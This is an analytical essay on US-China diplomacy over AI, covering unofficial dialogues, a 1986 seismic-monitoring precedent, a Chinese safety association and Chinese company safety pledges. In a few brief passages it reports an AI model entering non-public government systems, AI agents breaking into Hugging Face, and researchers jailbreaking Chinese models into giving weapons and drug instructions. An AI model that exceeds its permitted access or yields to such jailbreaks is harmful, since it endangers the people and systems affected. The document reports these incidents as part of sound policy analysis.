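In the dispute over Japanese cars, Tokyo learned from hints that Washington wanted a limit, but found out what limit would be acceptable only when an American official came to talk. Governments that are not ready for an official visit can hold unofficial meetings instead. These offer some of the deniability of a company pledge, and they also let the other side ask what a message means.

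### How unofficial talks carry information

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) defines Track 2 diplomacy as informal, non-governmental contact between private citizens or groups, without the serving officials who attend Track 1.5 talks. In practice, these citizens are often retired generals, former ambassadors and scholars who advise ministries. A think tank or university on each side usually picks them, and they have no authority to promise anything.

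Many semi-official talks follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal the speaker's identity or employer. Taken literally, the rule would stop an American participant from telling the State Department which Chinese scholar suggested an idea, though the department would badly want to know. Participants presumably follow the rule less strictly in private debriefings.

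American participants in a Track 2 meeting in Thailand in May 2024 met Pentagon officials beforehand to go over their plans and were due to meet them again afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One participant described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer". A former senior official assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, but didn't mind because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would arrive faster.

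Semi-official talks let a government test a position. In a hypothetical example, a retired Chinese ambassador remarks over dinner that some people in Beijing might agree to announce very large training runs in advance if Washington did the same. The Americans report this at home and come back three months later to ask what counts as "very large". If they instead never raise it again, nobody has refused an offer. If a newspaper reports the remark, the Chinese foreign ministry can say that the ambassador is retired and was not speaking for the government.

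The ambassador may also have been speaking only for himself, and repeated meetings help the Americans judge this. Suppose they think there is a 0.40 chance that he knows what his government is planning. Someone who knows will predict its next move correctly four times in five, while someone who is guessing will be right half the time. After four correct predictions in a row, their estimate rises to 0.81. A chief executive who announces one pledge gives foreigners no comparable way to check whether he speaks for anyone else.

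Participants in semi-official talks can reveal more than their governments want. Guest and Williams worry that they may disclose what their country's AI systems can do, either deliberately, to build trust, or in passing, while discussing where companies are investing. Such slips are closer to Jervis's indices than to signals, since no official chose to send them. They also give governments a reason to keep the best-informed people out of the talks.

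### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. It called for American seismologists to set up three stations around the main Soviet nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and for three matching stations around the American site in Nevada. Neither government signed the agreement. By July, Americans were recording ground movements at Karkaralinsk, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet site, in a region normally closed to foreigners.

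The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and called on the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused because it wanted to keep testing its own weapons and argued that it could not verify a ban. The Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its territory for decades, and in 1963 the two sides had failed to agree on a complete test ban partly because they could not settle how many inspections to allow each year.

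The NRDC's project grew out of contacts between scientists, including the NRDC physicist Thomas Cochran, Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, and Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy. Velikhov could negotiate as a scientist and then take the result to Gorbachev, whom he advised. Because the Academy was a state institution, officials in Washington could assume that the Soviet government had approved its decision to let foreigners with instruments into that part of Kazakhstan.

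An American analyst might have wanted to know whether the Soviet Union would accept foreign inspectors under a treaty, and whether it wanted a test ban for its own sake. What Moscow had revealed was different for each question.

Suppose the analyst put the chance that Moscow would accept inspectors at 0.20, and assumed that a willing government would admit the seismologists with probability 0.5 and an unwilling one with probability 0.05. After Moscow admitted them, the estimate would rise to 0.71. The probability for an unwilling government is low because admitting the seismologists went against a deep habit of secrecy, which such a government had strong reason to keep.

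The stations were much weaker evidence that Moscow sincerely wanted a ban. A government interested only in propaganda also had a good reason to admit the Americans, because their presence undermined Reagan's argument about verification. If a sincere government would admit them with probability 0.5 and an insincere one with probability 0.4, an estimate of 0.30 that Moscow was sincere rises only to 0.35.

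The Soviet government had also conceded less than the photographs suggested. During its moratorium there were no Soviet nuclear tests to record, and when it resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the tests. The stations could still measure background noise and how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock, both of which affect how small an explosion a monitoring network can detect.

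The Reagan administration gave the project little weight. It believed that a private group could not negotiate for the United States, and that the stations could not settle its complaints about the size of Soviet explosions if they did not record during tests. It preferred CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable buried near the explosion to measure its force. Officials would let Soviet seismologists visit the American sites only if they also attended a CORRTEX demonstration, and the Soviet side declined.

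Congress had less power over foreign policy than the Reagan administration, but it took the Soviet permission for monitoring more seriously. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for most nuclear tests for a year, provided that the Soviet Union also refrained from testing and accepted monitoring. Supporters could now argue that monitoring on Soviet soil was possible. The House dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

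The optimists were right about inspections. In September 1986 the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military exercises in Europe, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors into missile bases. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, using CORRTEX among other methods. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that foreign scientists and their Soviet colleagues had influenced Moscow's arms control decisions. But Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West for many reasons, and he might have accepted inspections without the NRDC.

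A government can usually permit a company pledge by doing nothing. To allow the stations, however, Soviet officials had to issue visas, open a closed region and overrule people who cared about secrecy, and American scientists could see that they had done so. An AI pledge would come closer to this if a government let foreign experts into a company's data centre to check whether the company was keeping it.

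### Unofficial talks about AI

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for about seven years. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) is a recorded conversation between two of the dialogue's American participants, the former officials R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass. Edelman said that such talks allow people to explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability in the outcomes". Both men described a dialogue that rests on mutual interest rather than trust. Hass added that some meetings produced nothing and others a sudden advance.

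Edelman also heard the Chinese side complain that technology moves faster than government. American officials say this constantly, he said, but it meant more coming from Beijing. That may be right, since the Chinese authorities don't readily admit to losing control of things. Still, a government that intended to race could easily say the same.

The group that met in Thailand worked on military AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that the two sides had talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until they wrote their definitions down. In one role-play, an imaginary country's weapon killed a pilot from another, and the country that owned the weapon said an algorithm had gone wrong. The participants concluded that nobody would believe this explanation in a tense relationship like the American-Chinese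 one. They then drafted standards for testing military AI and discussed how each side might investigate accidents, so that a government could back up such a claim with evidence.

AI companies have taken part in talks too. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, while companies such as Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance did not attend. A negotiator who was present told the newspaper that the White House and officials in Britain and China knew about the talks.

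If the negotiator was right, the American government tolerated the meetings, which is the lowest degree of involvement in the table at the start. Chinese participants from state-backed institutions could plausibly report to their government routinely. American participants came from competing companies with their own commercial interests, and the American government had no obligation to listen to them. The Chinese government probably learned more about the American laboratories than about the White House, and the laboratories may have learned more about the Chinese government than about their Chinese competitors.

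The most official of these meetings was the third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks sent representatives, and the Americans included people from the Asia Society, a New York non-profit, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The agenda covered political trust and trade as well as AI. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV announced the meeting, so Beijing evidently wanted it known. The announcement signals little beyond an interest in talking, because it gave the agenda but no results.

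### A Chinese association of uncertain standing

In February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that the British, American and other governments had created to study the risks of advanced AI. CnAISDA's website described it as "representing China" in dialogue with such institutes, but there was no clear sign that it was a government office, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025).

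The fullest account of the association is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. It describes the association as a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The association listed a Tsinghua address and telephone number. It appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people.

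The Chinese network originated partly abroad. Chinese scientists signed international statements about catastrophic AI risks in 2023, and China joined that year's summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes. Several Chinese groups then seem to have competed to become the national equivalent. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some people took as encouragement. With a network, the government did not have to choose among the groups.

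Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security centre at Tsinghua, wrote that the association had been "established with government support". Singer and colleagues found this claim credible but could not determine the association's relationship with the government. They thought the backing might have come from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning agency. Fu had announced the association in Paris and in a Hong Kong newspaper, but she did not appear on its website.

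The association is unusually well designed to give Beijing deniability. Beijing can treat a proposal as China's voice if a foreign government likes it, or say that some professors made it if it proves awkward. Yet foreigners have more reason to suspect state approval than they do with most company pledges, because several of the association's members are under ministries and it could hardly claim abroad to represent China if the government objected.

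Singer and colleagues think that the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. A government that prefers restraint would want that, and so would one that prefers to race, so the launch itself is close to a pooling outcome and reveals little about which type the government is. The association's mandate is also weak evidence, because it covers speaking abroad but does not appear to include testing Chinese models at home, so approving it placed no burden on the country's AI developers. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

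Singer and colleagues did find reasons to take the association's members seriously. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if nobody acted. Xi Jinping praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter. In April 2025, a study session of the Party's Politburo warned of "unprecedented risks" from AI and called for monitoring and emergency response systems. Seventeen Chinese companies also made safety commitments through a separate industry alliance. These facts are consistent with people like Yao gaining influence, but Singer and colleagues thought it was still unclear whether such people could change domestic policy.

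### Did the talks foreshadow the official channel?

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. Direct talks then lapsed for two years, until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and both sides agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. In late September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments formally announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

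Participants in the unofficial talks have claimed some credit for the earlier steps. An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the agenda in November 2023 without Track 2 dialogues, because officials needed help to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. The claim is plausible, but participants and the organisations that fund the meetings have an interest in believing it. The presidents also had other reasons to discuss AI, since ChatGPT had been public for a year and both countries had attended the Bletchley summit two weeks earlier.

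The official meeting of May 2024 casts doubt on strong claims that unofficial talks influenced official ones. Hass, whose dialogue with Tsinghua had been running for years, called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two governments had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. If unofficial talks had prepared the governments for the meeting, officials would probably have at least agreed on what it was about.

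The incident channel of 2026 is a better test, because an unofficial proposal for something similar is on record. On 12 May, days before the presidents met in Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, a leader of the dialogue with Brookings, called for cooperation in narrow areas where the two countries share risks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article published after the summit, lists her suggestions: technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel scenario exercises, discussions of terminology, and communication mechanisms for AI incidents. The governments agreed on the last of these about four months later. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected exchanges on testing advanced models before release.

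An American official who had treated Xiao's article as a hint of what Beijing would accept would have been right, but that does not show that Xiao was passing on a message or that officials got the idea from her. A communication channel is an obvious proposal. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, suggested incident reporting in the same week, and Washington and Moscow had set up their hotline in 1963. Good evidence that the talks had influence would be an official's notes tracing the proposal to them, or an unusual feature of the agreement that had appeared earlier only in them, but neither seems to be public.

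Other explanations fit the timing at least as well. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, and in July, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Such incidents gave both governments an immediate reason to want a way to warn each other. The people who negotiated the channel were also not the Track 2 groups' natural contacts. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the summit. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網, names Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, as the leaders of the talks.

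The unofficial talks were also a poor guide to when an agreement would come. Fu Ying had urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks as early as February 2025. Singer and colleagues note that in the same month Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". A Chinese signal of interest therefore produced no result for fifteen months, and the change in the meantime seems to have been mostly in Washington. The presidents agreed to the dialogue in May 2026, so the Track 1.5 meeting that August came too late to have inspired it.

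### The channel by the end of November

Even the official announcements differed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November". Both mentioned a channel for incidents, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other.

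In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and that the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

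Working out these details is harder than installing a telephone line. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff. Until those systems exist, a government can pass on only what it discovers itself or what a company chooses to report. A company's promise to report incidents could therefore be of practical use to a rival government, even if it isn't evidence of what the company's own government wants.

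Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), was more general. It said Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions.

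Official talks can leave a government nearly as much room for denial as unofficial ones. Bessent was describing what a foreign leader had agreed to, and Beijing could later say, without contradicting its own account, that Xi had only stated a general principle. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

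The Taiwanese newspaper article reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, but no public account of its results appears to have followed by the end of the month. At that point the incident channel was still an agreed intention, with no published procedures and no known alert. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. An observer trying to judge whether Washington preferred restraint had to weigh the incomplete channel against an export rule that had already been issued.

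### Talks and pledges side by side

The table compares the three kinds of unofficial message. Its entries are judgements about typical cases, and they would be different for a meeting full of serving officials or a pledge that a president has signed.

| | Track 1.5 talks | Semi-official body | Company pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Experts and former officials, with some serving officials present | Scholars and institutes with state ties | The company, often through its chief executive |
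| Main audience | The other side's participants and, through them, its officials | Foreign governments and institutes | Customers, investors, regulators and staff, with foreign governments reading along |
| Traceability to the state | Fairly high, because officials are in the room | Medium, because outsiders can see the ties but not who approved a statement | Low, unless an official convenes or signs it |
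| Chance to ask questions | Good, in private and over several meetings | Fairly good, at meetings and through correspondence | Almost none through the pledge itself |
| Public record | Thin: perhaps an agenda or a joint summary | Public statements, but little about internal decisions | Usually the full text |
| Cost to the government of disavowing the message | Moderate: its participants lose credibility and the other side may stop coming | Moderate to high: the body becomes less useful as a contact | Low: it can say that the company spoke for itself |

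The chance to ask questions matters most when words are ambiguous, as they often are between Chinese and English. DigiChina explains that the Chinese word for "safety" in this field, *anquan*, also means "security". Singer and colleagues add that early Chinese AI rules dealt largely with "content security", meaning that a system should not produce politically unwelcome material. An American who reads that a Chinese company has promised better AI *anquan* cannot tell from the word alone whether the promise is about preventing the design of a pathogen or censoring a chatbot, but could ask in a meeting.

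Questions at semi-official talks can also connect a company's pledge to its government. In the earlier example, a company pledge raised the estimated probability that the other government preferred restraint from 0.30 to 0.41. Suppose an American at a Track 1.5 meeting then asks whether Beijing would let foreigners check a similar promise, and a Chinese participant answers with a detailed yes at the next meeting. If that answer is twice as likely when the government prefers restraint as when it doesn't, the estimate rises to 0.58, which is enough to justify the small reciprocal step discussed earlier.

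A race-preferring government could still tell its participants to say yes, and if it did so as often as a sincere government would, the estimate would stay at 0.41. Private questions are more useful for learning what the other side is offering than for judging whether it is sincere. But a false yes becomes harder to maintain as the questions get more specific, because the next request may be for a date and the name of a data centre. The NRDC's scientists were making specific requests within weeks, and Moscow had to let them in or end the talks.

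A company that publishes a pledge rarely faces this sort of questioning from a foreign government. It writes for several audiences, and vague wording may suit it commercially. Even a company that wanted to answer could explain only its own plans. If a Chinese official asked an American chief executive whether the US government would accept inspections, the executive would usually not know.

Pledges have one advantage over talks. Anybody can read them, so journalists, employees and foreign analysts can notice when a company breaks its word. For unofficial meetings, outsiders depend on what participants choose to reveal, often anonymously. Secrecy can also cause trouble at home. A legislator who would ignore a published safety policy may be alarmed to learn that the company's staff met Chinese state-backed experts in Geneva without telling the public.

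## Chinese AI pledges and the state bodies behind them

Chinese AI companies have joined five published sets of AI pledges since May 2024. The British and South Korean governments organised the first, and bodies with ties to the Chinese state organised the other four. A foreign official who hopes to learn about Beijing from these pledges has to work out whom those bodies answer to and how much of each pledge concerns dangers that another country would care about.

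### From Seoul to Wuzhen

Zhipu, a Beijing start-up also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes the core of the text as red lines, meaning that each company would decide which capabilities were too dangerous and plan what to do if a model reached them. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, Britain's technology secretary said that companies, "including from China", had promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate.

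The organisers had approached other Chinese companies, which did not sign. Singer cautions that they may still have been interested. They may have disliked the terms, been discouraged by an official, or been waiting for a sign from Beijing that signing was safe. No Chinese state body convened or signed the text, so the government seems to have tolerated Zhipu's signature.

The next pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), came from inside China that December. Seventeen companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, DeepSeek and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. So did China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. The state controls both telecoms groups, so Beijing could hardly claim that those two signed without its knowledge.

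The signatories promised to appoint safety teams, "red-team" models before release (have specialists attack them to find weaknesses), protect data, secure their infrastructure, tell the public about their models' limits and risks, and research frontier safety. The last promise mentioned "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

In July 2025, the state academy that had led this work published a revised version of the pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It did so under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that represents China abroad. *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, compares the two versions. The first five promises stayed the same. The sixth added a clause about misuse in "high-risk scenarios" but dropped its references to agents and robots. A new seventh promise committed companies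 to join international discussions and share their experience of managing risks.

The English text of the revised version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), describes self-discipline as critical to gaining the trust of "the international community". The same sentence in Chinese has only "society" (社会). This may be loose translation, but it suggests that somebody had foreign readers in mind. If so, the text is closer to one of Jervis's signals than to an index, and a rival should discount it accordingly.

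A pact on how AI agents collect, process and use personal information followed in July 2026. The Internet Society of China, an industry association, released it with Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies as first signatories, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Some of the pact probably repeats duties the companies already had under China's 2021 personal information law.

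The Wuzhen convention of 4 November 2026 had 20 founding members and eight measures. The China Federation of Internet Societies, an umbrella body, helped to organise it. The academy said the convention carried out an instruction to "strengthen industry self-discipline" in a government document on AI agents, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》*. Several ministries had issued that document in May, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). The government could still disown the convention's wording, but not the idea that companies should make such promises.

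### The academy, the alliance and the ministry

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). CAICT also runs the AI Industry Alliance. It provides the alliance's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general. Singer adds that the ministry guides the alliance. So when the alliance sends a company a draft pledge, the draft comes from the ministry's own research institute.

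The academy has other business with the same companies. It has run AI safety tests since April 2024 and works with the alliance to persuade companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Concordia also describes it as important in policy advice and standard-setting. The GATT panel in the Japanese chip case asked whether companies had sufficient incentives to comply with an official request. A company that refused to sign a pledge would disappoint the academy, which tests its products, helps write its standards and advises its regulators, and that is probably a sufficient incentive to sign.

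The academy has made little effort to hide the state's role. In the notice accompanying CnAISDA's framework, it wrote that China had actively promoted voluntary safety commitments by leading companies, and that foreign colleagues at the conference had praised the results. At the same session, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, confirmed that institutions had set up the network "with the support of the government". Concordia believes this was the first public confirmation from an official, so the government's support for the network was harder to deny after July 2025 than at its launch.

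Still, the industry ministry is only one part of the government, and it exists largely to help Chinese industry grow. The Cyberspace Administration of China polices online content and oversees the committee that writes the country's AI safety standards. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes fierce competition between Chinese agencies, whose influence shifts as leaders worry more about growth or more about control. A pledge that the academy drafted is therefore good evidence of what the industry ministry finds acceptable, but weaker evidence of what Xi Jinping would accept in a negotiation with Washington.

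DeepSeek signed the alliance's commitments in December 2024. Singer and Sheehan write that many Chinese AI companies had fairly wide latitude over frontier safety before early 2025. After its R1 model made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, provincial authorities reportedly began to screen its investors, and some employees reportedly surrendered their passports. If DeepSeek signed a similar text now, a foreign reader could infer more about Beijing's wishes and less about the company's own.

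### Promises about frontier risk and promises about everything else

A foreign government has good reason to care whether a Chinese model can help someone make a pathogen or can act outside its operators' control, because the harm could cross borders, but little reason to care whether a Chinese shopping agent mishandles a customer's address. Promises to prevent these cross-border dangers are also relevant to a race between states because they can slow a company down.

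| Text | Promises about frontier risk | Other promises | Visible role of the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 (Zhipu) | Set red lines, and do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be mitigated | Transparency about what models can do | Tolerates |
| Alliance, December 2024 (17 companies) | Red-team before release; study uncontrollable agents and robots | Data protection, secure infrastructure, reliability in fields such as finance and medicine | Convenes, through the academy |
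| Revised framework, July 2025 (22 listed companies) | Assess misuse in high-risk scenarios; share experience abroad | As before, plus AI education and training | Convenes, with a planning official speaking at the launch |
| Data pact, July 2026 (31 companies) | None reported | Handling of personal information by agents | An industry association convenes |
| Wuzhen, November 2026 (20 founding members) | Monitor agents and cut them off if they behave abnormally | Compatible agents, user rights, wider adoption, open technology | Convenes, carrying out a government document |

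Only the Seoul text contains a condition under which a company would stop. The December 2024 signatories promised to set "realistic" risk baselines, which each company can define for itself, and did not say what they would do if a model crossed one. They said they would test large models most carefully in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, a list that omits biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company could keep all of these promises without delaying a model any longer than testing takes.

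The Wuzhen convention comes closest to addressing frontier risk in its security measure. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the measure calls for risk assessment, monitoring, behavioural controls and automatic "circuit breakers" to stop agents from exceeding their permissions, leaking private data or going out of control. Users are to keep final control over important matters. These are sensible rules for operating a product, and a company that wants to sell agents to banks would need most of them anyway. Much of the rest of the convention is about making different companies' agents work together and getting more people to use them.

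The academy's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), presents safety as a condition of growth. It places a "safety core" inside a "development flywheel" and argues that industry needs both in order to develop sustainably. A government that wanted to race could readily endorse both this position and the data pact, so neither should change a rival's estimate of China's intentions.

### Convergence, or a different idea of safety

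Singer's article gives the most hopeful reading of the December 2024 commitments. He found that they closely resembled the Seoul text, sometimes using identical language, and concluded that Seoul had directly inspired them. In his account, China often prepares to join an international effort by first launching a domestic version in its own political vocabulary. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023.

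Singer also noticed the missing red lines and suggested that they might have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI and would not repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case for convergence between states, because the Chinese version adopted the parts of the Seoul text that a fast-moving industry can easily follow and omitted the part that would be hard to follow.

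The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, doubts that the two sides mean the same thing by "safety". Its researcher Alex Colville compared the pledge with standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to those standards, which cover 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. The standards also require "red-teaming", which the pledge promises. Under the standards, this means asking a model at least 2,000 test questions and updating the set every month. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

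Huawei retrained an openly available DeepSeek model and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Safe. "Safe" here has a political meaning as well as the ordinary one, because Huawei trained the model to avoid politically sensitive content and also not to produce toxic speech or encourage crime. Business Today (2025) reported Huawei's claim that the model blocked politically sensitive content almost every time in ordinary use, but only about 40 per cent of the time when users disguised their requests.

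Colville's argument also implies that a promise to test a chatbot for forbidden political content isn't a pledge of restraint. Such a pledge has to go beyond the law, and companies must already register a public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration and meet its standards before launching it. Testing whether a model helps with weapons or shows signs of evading control would count, but the companies' pledge does not clearly promise either.

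Yet the people behind the pledges also seem to have catastrophic risks in mind. At the July 2025 conference, Yu warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, published a framework with Concordia that sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, and the laboratory tested 18 leading models against it. Chinese institutions were therefore able to write red lines, but the companies' pledges still had none.

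### The supposed second round

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged China by whether its companies keep their pledges. It reported that none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. It also reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from a second round of Chinese commitments in July 2025. If China's most famous AI company had withdrawn from a pledge backed by the industry ministry, foreign governments would have had reason to pay attention.

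The evidence that DeepSeek withdrew is poor. The July 2025 framework was a revised text in the name of the network's members, and it lists no companies. The academy and the alliance also opened a website about the commitments, where Concordia found the original 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, and five new ones (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE). For the following months, the academy planned disclosure and testing with the companies that had signed. DeepSeek could therefore be missing from the new announcements without having left. It is less clear whether the original 17 ever formally accepted the new clauses on misuse and international cooperation.

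In March 2025 the academy began collecting examples of how companies were keeping their promises, and it published short summaries of 43 common practices on the website. Concordia called the summaries relatively generic and found little in them about what any individual company did. They show that the academy followed up on the pledge, which does not happen in many voluntary schemes, but an outsider could not use them to check whether DeepSeek or Alibaba had kept its promises.

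Whether a company keeps its pledge is mainly evidence about the company, and a broken pledge need not mean that its government was insincere. But company and government are harder to separate in China than elsewhere. The ministry got 17 competitors to back one text, so it could presumably have pressed Zhipu to publish its red lines if it had considered them important. A rival government can therefore infer a little about the ministry's priorities from Zhipu's failure to publish them.

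### What Chinese companies publish

The broadest evidence on conduct comes from SemiAnalysis, a California research firm that reviewed 857 model releases by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 releases, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine releases had a result at or before launch, according to The Indian Express. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and the other 13 presumably had some statement short of a test result.

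SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it belonged to a named model and concerned something like harmful output, privacy, refusal of requests or dangerous capabilities. A general claim to have tested a model did not qualify. The Arabic news site Arab48 explains that SemiAnalysis also did not extend a flagship model's result to its smaller versions. The share would probably be higher if each model family counted once. Of the 857 releases, 116 were research models. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, since the companies name and count versions differently.

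The count measures what companies publish, and companies may test in private. Baptista's Reuters report, *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, gives this caveat near the top. DeepSeek may be an example. *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (South China Morning Post, 2025) cites a source who said the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks, though it had announced no results.

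The count is also not a direct test of the pledges. It begins in 2021, so many of the releases came before any pledge was made. Two of the nine developers, Moonshot and StepFun, are not among the original 17 signatories or the five later ones. The signatories promised to disclose their safety measures and to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limits and risks, but not to publish test results. A low rate of publication is therefore compatible with the wording of the pledge, which required so little that a company could meet it with a few vague paragraphs.

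SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for the share of all American releases, including minor versions, that had safety reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published such reports for some major launches. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which allows a partial comparison, put Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business well behind the three leading companies. It placed two American companies, xAI and Meta, in the same lower group, so the gap partly reflects how careful individual companies are, whatever their nationality.

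SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. These tests would matter most to a rival government. The finding does not depend on how versions are counted.

Outsiders have tested some Chinese models. The China Media Project reported in *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* that its researchers had used a simple, well-known trick to get instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and explosives from DeepSeek and Alibaba models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American reference models, though it seemed harder to manipulate than other openly available Chinese models. CAISI is part of a rival government, and the China Media Project's test was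 informal, but both results are consistent with the companies not having made frontier safety a priority.

### Official policy before and after

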